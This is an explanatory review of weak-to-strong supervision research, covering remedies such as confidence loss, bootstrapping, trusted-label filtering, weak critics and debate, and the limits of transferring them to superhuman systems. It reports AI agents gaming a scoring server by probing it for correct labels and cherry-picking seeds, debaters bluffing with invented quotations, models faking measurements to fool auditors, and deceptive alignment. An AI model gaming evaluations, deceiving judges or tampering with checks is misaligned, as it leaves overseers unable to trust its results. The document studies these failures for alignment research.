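| Mahmoud and colleagues | Two models | Three sizes with the weak judge, one with the strong | Unclear |
| Gao and colleagues | Many reward models, two of them with both policies | Two sizes | 0.4 to 500 times |
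| Pan and colleagues | Nine fixed formulas | Many sizes | No judge model |
| Engels and colleagues | Many models | Many models, without training | Measured in Elo instead |

No crossed experiment has had a language model judge policies that are clearly better than it is, both at solving problems and at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge but only one policy. That policy overtook the judge during training, so the gap widened as exploitation grew. The amount of training also increased, so with only one policy we can't tell whether the wider gap or the additional training was responsible.

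A useful experiment would train policies of at least four or five sizes against each of several judges, and continue well past the point where accuracy peaks. With only two or three sizes, a sudden change like the one in the motorway example could easily fall outside the range. The researchers would also need to measure each judge's AUC on every policy's answers before and during training. If larger policies exploited the same judge more, those measurements would show whether the larger policies' mistakes were harder to spot from the start or the policies were better at finding the judge's weaknesses during training.

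## Which remedies work, and do they hold as the gap widens?

Several remedies recover much of what weak supervision loses, but researchers have tested only a few of them at more than one gap. A training objective called the confidence loss helped most where the gap was widest, at least on yes-or-no language tasks. Bootstrapping through intermediate models helped at wide gaps in chess and did little elsewhere. Debate kept a weak judge accurate for longer, but researchers tested it with only one size of policy.

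Any remedy needs information that the weak labels lack. Most of the methods below draw it from the strong model's existing knowledge, so they can fail when the model's own answers are wrong or uncertain. Others rely on correct labels from another source.

### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

In plain fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions, the student's target is the supervisor's probability of "yes". The confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced, mixes that probability with the student's own answer, rounded to a definite yes (1) or no (0):

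target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's rounded answer

The weight α on the student's own answers starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This lets the student learn what the task is from the labels before its own answers count for more.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.7. In plain fine-tuning, the target is 0.2. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.80, so training makes the student more confident in "yes" even though the supervisor's answer is "no".

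With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The researchers gave the largest students a higher α, which may explain part of this trend. But they kept GPT-4 and about half the language datasets out of their development work, so the gain doesn't come only from tuning on the test.

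The student improved mainly by copying fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of settings, it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor's labels it was trained on. It also overfitted less. At large gaps, using correct answers to decide when to stop training would have added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 under plain fine-tuning.

The method moves its cut-off for rounding so that exactly half the answers in each batch count as "yes", which suits the datasets because the researchers had balanced them that way. Moving the cut-off made little difference in most settings but a large difference in a few. The adjustment is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it can't easily be used to train a model that writes code or holds conversations.

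### When the student is confidently wrong

The confidence loss reinforces the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong. Once α reaches 0.75, the target for any answer that the student rounds to "yes" is at least 0.75, even if the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of zero. The label on that example then can't reverse the student's answer by itself. Training on other examples still can, and the moving cut-off complicates this, but the method tends to preserve the answers the student gave early in training.

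If the pretraining data repeats an old medical myth and the supervisor has learned the correct fact, plain fine-tuning would push the student towards the fact, while the confidence loss could entrench the myth. This is probably why the confidence loss can hurt performance at small gaps, where the supervisor is more often right when the student is wrong. It also helped little or hurt performance on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

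A belief can also be accurate without being what the supervisor wants. In the earlier example about stealing electricity, helpfulness data led a student to prefer the harmful reply. Adding the confidence loss at that point would strengthen that preference. Yang and colleagues did not test the loss as a countermeasure, so its effect on selective misbehaviour is unknown. The loss also reinforces a student's confidence whether the student is confident about the truth or about what a person would say.

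### Making the student's knowledge easier to reach

For reward modelling, the remedy that worked best for Burns and colleagues was to train the student on the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies before it saw any weak labels. The student learned to predict this text without being told which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Stopping at the best point in training, which requires correct labels to identify, brought PGR to 30–40%. However, humans or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the student may have learned from better material than its supervisor could provide.

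Another result suggests that a student trained on weak labels may contain more information about the correct answers than its outputs show. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on the student's features with correct labels was 72% accurate. Fine-tuning the student on weak labels first raised the classifier's accuracy to 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. The weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the features, but training the classifier still required correct labels.

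### Methods found by automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods. The agents used the same pair of small Qwen models as the two human researchers mentioned earlier. They proposed ideas, trained models, shared findings and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. In five days they reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, compared with the humans' 0.23. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

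The best method that the study sets out in detail scored 0.93. It works in four steps:

1. Find a direction in the student's internal activity that separates better replies from worse ones, without using labels. The weak labels only decide which end of it means "better".
2. Train the student mostly on pairs where this direction and the supervisor agree.
3. Make small random changes to the student's parameters, and move towards those that make its choices more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places.
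4. Combine the predictions of 16 students trained this way, leaving out extreme values.

Consistency is a useful check, but it does not guarantee correctness. A student that always preferred the longer reply would be perfectly consistent.

Another method, which scored 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence whose reliability varies from case to case. Suppose the student's judgement gives reply A a 30% chance of being better, and the supervisor picks A. If the supervisor picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it isn't, the odds that A is better become (0.3/0.7) × (0.7/0.4) = 0.75, or a 43% chance, so the new label still leans towards B. With a more reliable supervisor, whose rates are 95% and 5%, the chance would rise to 89%. The method estimates these rates without correct labels, trains the student on the revised labels, and then repeats the estimate with the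 improved student.

The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on tasks not used in the search, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

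A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, improved performance by only half a point, which was within the noise. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the trial used the method that scored 0.78, so it is weak evidence about whether the 0.97 method would transfer. Anthropic's summary instead says that the trial used the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reported that the winning method had failed in production. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the trial failed because the production model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and they tried only one simple way of eliciting those preferences.

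The agents also gamed the score:

- In mathematics, one skipped the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right.
- In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- Agents extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many random seeds, kept the one with the highest test score and used it to train the next generation.

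Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so picking the best of many honest attempts could also have inflated the winning score. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. All three scores come from one pair of models, and the researchers warn that ideas found on small models may not work on large ones.

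### Taking smaller steps

Bootstrapping splits one wide gap into several narrow ones by having a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one still. In chess, Burns and colleagues placed two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student, and used 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising as students grew, whereas it had flattened under direct supervision, and the largest students gained most.

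Suppose four models, from smallest to largest, would solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of puzzles after training on correct labels. If the smallest supervises the largest directly and PGR is 10%, the largest reaches 26%. If each model instead supervises the next larger one and PGR is 40% at each step, the three students reach about 28%, 41% and 56%.

Splitting the gap works in chess because small steps recovered a larger share of it than big ones. On the language tasks, larger students recovered more, so splitting the gap could help less, and preliminary tests showed only small improvements. In reward modelling there was no improvement. That is slightly puzzling, because the same arithmetic predicts that the largest model would reach 31% instead of 26% even if every step recovered just 10%. The gain may have been too small to detect. It is also possible that a student trained on weak labels makes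 a worse supervisor than its accuracy suggests, because it has picked up mistakes that larger models learn easily.

Bootstrapping also reduced selective misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the final student and tried each model between it and the weak supervisor as an intermediate. Deception scores were consistently lower than under direct supervision, though still well above zero, and accuracy improved. They suggest that the intermediate model can handle some cases its own supervisor can't, which leaves fewer cases where the final student can deceive. The noisy-label explanation predicts the same improvement, because a better intermediate supervisor gives more accurate labels in the cases the original supervisor can't handle.

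### Choosing which labels to learn from

A simpler remedy is to discard labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. In Yang and colleagues' test, keeping only confident, correct labels did not reduce selective misbehaviour.

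A supervisor's stated confidence may be a poor guide to which of its labels are right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) therefore trained a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activity at the end of its answer to estimate whether the label is right. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the supervisor's labels on other questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

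The selected labels can be very accurate even when the supervisor is weak. One supervisor, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved only 6.9% of the chess test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels chosen for training were correct. Even a poor player gets some puzzles right if the pool is large enough, and the network can find many of those correct answers.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students of several sizes under the same supervisor. The PGRs below follow from the accuracies they report:

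| Task and supervisor | Student | PGR, unfiltered labels | PGR, trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge, OLMo2 1B | 7B | 85% | 100% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge, OLMo2 1B | 13B | 83% | 99% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B | 7B | 35% | 52% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B | 13B | 38% | 50% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B | 8B | 89% | 103% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B | 14B | 95% | 113% |

On the knowledge questions, PGR overstates the benefit of unfiltered labels, because the students were already far more accurate than their supervisor before training. The 13B student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9% on trusted labels and 81.2% on correct ones. Unfiltered labels produced 12% of the gain that correct labels did, compared with 48% for the 7B student. Trusted labels produced 96% of that gain for the 13B student and 99% for the 7B. This is some of the clearest evidence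 that a remedy can keep working when plain fine-tuning becomes less effective with a larger student.

It worked better in some settings than in others. On chess, the OLMo2 students still had about half the gap left. In competition mathematics, filtering raised a 4B student's accuracy from 19.6% to 22.0%, but an 8B student's only from 26.0% to 26.6%.

PGRs above 100% mean that training on trusted labels worked better than training on the same number of correct labels. Most of that advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but used the official correct moves, the 14B student scored 43.6%, close to the 44.1% it scored with its supervisor's moves. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but that alone did not explain the gain for large students. When the researchers matched the difficulty and left the labels otherwise unfiltered, only the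 1.7B and 4B students improved.

Filtering also made bootstrapping more effective. In chess, a chain of Qwen3 models ending with the 14B student raised the student's accuracy from 38.1% to 39.1% with unfiltered labels, and from 44.1% to 48.2% with trusted labels. The 48.2% was also higher than the 46.1% from direct supervision by an 8B model.

The method's main drawback is that it needs correct labels for a related task, whereas RAVEN learns how much weight to give each supervisor without correct labels. The scoring network transferred well between sets of questions in the same format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The students in the study had no conflicting goal, so the results don't show whether cleaner labels would reduce selective misbehaviour.

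### A weak critic instead of a weak labeller

A weak model may be able to suggest that something is missing from an answer even if it couldn't answer the question itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have the strong model write an answer, the weak model comment on it, and the strong model revise it.

Without any training, a critic with 3.8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 1.5 points, from 50.5% to 52.0%. On competition mathematics, a Qwen3 critic with 1.7 billion parameters raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

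Some of the improvement may come from giving the strong model a second try. On the instruction test, it scored 68.3% even with critiques chosen because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one, well above its score without a critique. A fairer comparison would let the strong model revise its answer with no critique, or with one it wrote itself.

To make the benefit permanent, Jin and colleagues train the strong model to answer without a critique as it would with one. The training reduces the difference between the probabilities the model gives each token with and without the critique in view. At the best checkpoints, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on following instructions and from 38.2% to 42.7% on science questions, but accuracy on science questions had fallen back to 39.3% by the final round of training.

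This is weaker supervision than labelling, but the training still relies on correct answers, because it keeps a critique only if the critique is relevant and the revised answer is correct. People could not apply that filter if they couldn't check the answers. The experiments also used one pair of models for each task, so they cannot show whether a critic remains useful when the strong model is much further ahead.

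### Debate in front of a weak judge

In reinforcement learning, the policy can help the judge by criticizing its own solutions. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems as "Alice" and to argue as "Bob" that Alice's solutions are wrong. Alice's reward is still the share of the judge's votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest, so he gains by exposing errors that the judge would otherwise miss.

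Debate kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer than in the baseline without a critic, described earlier. Alice's accuracy also stayed near its peak, where the baseline's fell. This matters more than the height of the peak, since nobody without an answer key could tell when to stop. The peaks were fairly close:

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
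| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct final answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge-only baseline and training on correct answers. It raised the usual performance gap recovered (PGR), which is measured from the judge's own score, from about 0.56 to 0.76.

To keep training stable in debate, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning alone could delay exploitation, so Bob's arguments may be only part of the reason the judge stayed accurate for longer. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much the arguments contributed.

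Bob can exploit the judge too. In early tests without word limits, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but stopped him from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier problems and found that solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

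The experiment with a weakened judge, described earlier, comes closest to testing remedies at a wider gap. Debate helped, and letting Alice reply helped further, although the reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. The versions with and without the reply both used debate, so slower training is a less likely explanation for the gain from the reply. Bob still often bluffed to the weakened judge, inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the problem.

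In another experiment, the researchers used correct answers to train Bob to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. That slow improvement might limit debate with a stronger policy.

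## How far do these experiments carry over to people supervising more capable systems?

These experiments carry over only partly. Burns and colleagues single out two differences, both of which make the results look better than they should. Future systems will probably be able to copy their supervisors more easily than these students could, and people may have more trouble drawing out what those systems know.

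### Students that knew little about their supervisors

The students had learned little in pretraining about how small language models make mistakes, but a future system may have learned a lot about how people make them. It could then easily fit the labels by copying its supervisor. Larger students in these experiments agreed less with their supervisors' errors, but that trend might then stop or even reverse.

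The experiment that put the supervisor's answer into every question gives an idea of the worst case. Plain fine-tuning recovered almost none of the gap, and the confidence loss did little better. Its average PGR fell from about 80% to 4.6%, with real gains on only some of the tasks. This suggests that the most effective remedy at wide gaps depends on the supervisor's answers being hard to predict. The drop would probably be smaller for a real system, which would have to guess what a person will say, whereas these students could read the answer in the prompt.

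Using older models as supervisors would not necessarily avoid the problem. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their set-up may be realistic if each generation of models judges the next. However, the newer model may have been trained on a lot of text that the older one wrote. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the OpenAI paper, argues that a student could easily learn to mimic its supervisor if its pretraining data contained much of the supervisor's output.

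### Knowledge that people had already written down

The students' pretraining data probably also included examples of people doing many of the tasks. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely, for example, that simple science questions like those in one of their datasets appeared there in some form. A superhuman system might learn things that nobody has written down, perhaps by trial and error. Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit, so this difference also makes their results too optimistic.

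Some of Burns and colleagues' results suggest that the knowledge was easy to elicit. On many of seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning on correct labels. When the examples used the weak supervisor's labels instead, the largest models matched or beat models given plain fine-tuning. They suspect that earlier exposure to the tasks helped prompting more than it helped fine-tuning.

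They also tried a case where the student had never seen a label. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two newer vision models that had learned from images alone, with no names for anything in them. The researchers kept the students' features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images:

| Student | Supervisor | Student on weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
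|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that was never expressed in words during pretraining. But people can easily name the objects in a photograph, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that people lack. PGR was lower for the student with the higher ceiling, although two models with different designs aren't enough to establish a trend.

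The LessWrong post draws a stronger conclusion from the usual explanation of weak-to-strong generalization. If weak labels work by pointing the student to behaviour it has already seen, they can bring out little better than the best behaviour in the pretraining data, which in many fields means the performance of top human experts. A student might still go further because of how neural networks happen to generalize, but the usual explanation gives no reason to expect it.

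### The truth, or what a person would believe

The "human simulator" comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. The system then picks actions whose forecasts look good to people.

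Some of those actions could be too complicated for anyone to follow. Such an action might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, and the forecast would still look good. But to forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the real room, and the developers would like to get that information out of it.

So they train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal calculations. They can train it only on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters could come out of this training:

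- A direct translator finds the predictor's own conclusion about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

Here is a made-up set of 1,000 training scenes, together with a kind of scene that the training leaves out:

| Scene | In training | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
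|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | 500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows an empty stand | 400 | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | 100 | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and sends the camera a perfect fake picture | 0 | None | No | Yes |

Both reporters agree with all 1,000 labels, so they get the same training score and training does not favour the honest one. Now suppose the people labelling the scenes overlook the taped photograph 10 times and write "yes". The direct translator disagrees with those 10 labels, but a human simulator that can predict the oversights still agrees with all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

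A human simulator is an extreme case of error copying, but from outside it would look like selective misbehaviour, because it is right where its supervisors can check and wrong where they can't. It has no second goal and gains nothing from the errors. Researchers who find this pattern in a very capable student would have to rule out simulation, as well as the noisy labels discussed earlier, before concluding that the student is misbehaving selectively.

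Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the translator rather than the simulator, because the predictor already does most of the processing needed to understand the scene. But they argue that nobody has shown this must happen, and they want a method that works even in the worst case.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one way to tell a human simulator from an honest reporter. Two scenes can have identical video even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answer to both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by saying "yes" to the theft and "no" to the safe diamond, so the method still needs a way to determine which answer belongs to which scene.

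### Training on reliable labels, testing on unreliable ones

Researchers began to test this worry on real models in 2023. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether a good outcome happened. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they can all be positive even though the outcome never happened.

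One of the four recasts the diamond story as short computer programs. Three measurements check the vault's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". A program might remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and rewrite the code that reports the other two properties. The model learns to predict the measurements on all the programs. The researchers then look for a detector that gives real successes higher scores than faked ones, without using any correct labels from the untrusted set. A detector that scores at random would rank a real success above a faked one half the time.

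On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on correct labels. None came close according to the main text, but all four did according to the summary table. On programming problems, where tests could pass even though the function was wrong, no technique closed much of the gap.

The most worrying result came from stories in which an AI must reach a profit target and sometimes fools its auditor instead. Detectors trained only on the trusted stories fit every one of them, but then ranked real successes above faked ones significantly less than half the time, which is worse than chance. A detector trained on correct labels was almost perfect, so the information needed to tell real successes from faked ones was available.

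The best technique for the stories used examples in which the measurements disagreed. Disagreement often means that someone tried to tamper and partly failed, so these examples give the detector evidence that the trusted set lacks. The technique might become less useful as systems improve, because a system that always tampered successfully would leave no such examples.

A few months later, EleutherAI researchers and their colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 41 + 23 = 74.

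The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either, and only Bob's questions show which one it learned.

The best probe mostly tracked the truth. Its AUC on Bob's hard questions was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to follow Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels for Alice. Mallen and colleagues count this as recovering 75% of the gap, although their PGR compares probes rather than models' answers. Probes on middle layers worked best, while those on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give.

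Recovery also rose with the capability of the underlying model, across models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. This is one of the few trends in this area that favours stronger systems. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needed no examples of Bob. It learned the model's normal activity on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of about 0.95.

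These probes probably did so much better than the detectors for faked profits partly because Mallen and colleagues had just trained their models to give correct answers under Alice's name, while Roger and colleagues' models had learned only to predict measurements. Mallen and colleagues consider their setup more realistic because the aim is to supervise systems that know the answers. But a system trained to give correct answers may also represent them in a form that is unusually easy to find. The supervisor's labels were also all correct, and a single predictable mistake in them would favour a human simulator.

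*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applied the same test to recurrent networks, a different architecture. A harder extension would use labels from a supervisor that makes predictable mistakes and a system that nobody had taught the right answers.

Burns and colleagues ran a simpler test. They fine-tuned models on correct labels for easy problems and tested them on hard ones, so difficulty alone limited how far the training carried over. In chess, they trained on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on puzzles above 2000 they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, although harder training examples generally helped.

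### Policies told to be misaligned

In most of these experiments, the student had no incentive to make its supervisor fail. Kenton and colleagues tried to give their policy one through its instructions. In their debate experiments, they told Alice, the solver, to give a wrong final answer. In some runs they also told Bob, the critic, to lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

At first the policy followed the instruction. Alice made unexplained leaps or careless omissions, and sometimes revealed this by writing that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then overrode the instruction. Alice's accuracy started much lower than with ordinary instructions but rose to about the same peak, and her behaviour became indistinguishable from that of an ordinary Alice.

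Bob's instruction did not fade in the same way. He often bluffed and invented arithmetic errors in front of the weakened judge, and training did not correct this because the judge kept believing him. The judge's verdicts got worse, though Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. Telling Bob instead to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because he got more reward for attacking them.

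The reward mattered more than the prompt, which is reassuring only about misbehaviour that the judge can detect. Suppose a policy can solve all of 100 problems. The judge can check 80 of them and accepts anything on the other 20:

| Policy | Answers approved | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 100 |
| Always wrong, as instructed | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong only where the judge cannot check | 100 | 80 |

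Training puts strong pressure on the second policy to change and none on the third. Kenton and colleagues' instruction was to give wrong answers everywhere, so it produced the kind of misalignment that is easiest to train away.

A prompted disposition is also weak evidence about a trained one because the policy can drop an instruction by learning to ignore a few sentences. Kenton and colleagues think this took about the first 20% of training in the runs without a critic. A disposition that earlier training built into the model's parameters may have no single source like this to ignore, and it could include a habit of behaving well under supervision. Kenton and colleagues call their test "relatively mild" and leave learned misalignment to future work. They cite a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to be deceptive and found that the behaviour survived safety training.

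Even without misalignment, it is a large step from mathematics to the work people most need help judging. A maths answer is right or wrong, and a careful judge can sometimes work it out. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones when a question has no agreed answer. They also warn that a gap between people and a superhuman system could produce different kinds of failure. The study in which human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training is some evidence that people are vulnerable too, but its models were far from superhuman.

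### Four ways to read the evidence

Burns and colleagues describe their results as "highly encouraging". They adopt a plan that two of them, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, proposed in 2023. Developers would align a model just capable enough to do alignment research, then use it to align much stronger ones. Weak supervision would then have to cover only a limited gap, perhaps a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, less than the factor of ten million in their experiments. On this reading, better methods should keep PGR high across that gap, since a stronger model should already understand the task well.

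They are optimistic about the research but not about current practice, and they conclude that plain human-level supervision won't be enough to align superhuman models. The LessWrong post reports second-hand that one of the paper's authors was no longer working on the approach because it sometimes fails.

Yang and colleagues read their results as a warning. They expect that as the capability gap between student and supervisor widens, the supervisor will be unable to see a growing share of the student's errors. If they are right, a rising PGR would not be reassuring, because average accuracy can improve while the remaining errors become harder to catch. The evidence for this prediction has the weaknesses described earlier, but a student that acted as a human simulator would produce the predicted pattern without any deception.

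According to the LessWrong post, weak-to-strong generalization should work for a while and then stop. A student must be much stronger than its supervisor to reproduce it exactly, just as a computer must be much more powerful than an old games console to emulate it exactly. Widening the capability gap may therefore help at first. Once the student can simulate its supervisor well and has enough labels to learn from, its performance should fall back towards the supervisor's. The post gives no estimate of where this would happen. It proposes limiting the total influence of weak labels, so that generating more of them cannot force the student to mimic its supervisor.

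It is also possible that almost nothing in these results carries over to systems with goals of their own. Burns and colleagues come close to conceding this. Their plan assumes that pretrained models have no long-term goals and so are not "deceptively aligned", a term for models that behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later. They list this as an assumption to test and say that it may not hold. If it fails, PGR at one gap between supervisor and student is a poor guide to PGR at the next. A system with its own aims could match its supervisor's labels or improve on them, whichever served those aims, so there would be no reason to expect a particular trend. A better test would first train a hidden goal into the student, then put it under weak supervisors at several different gaps.
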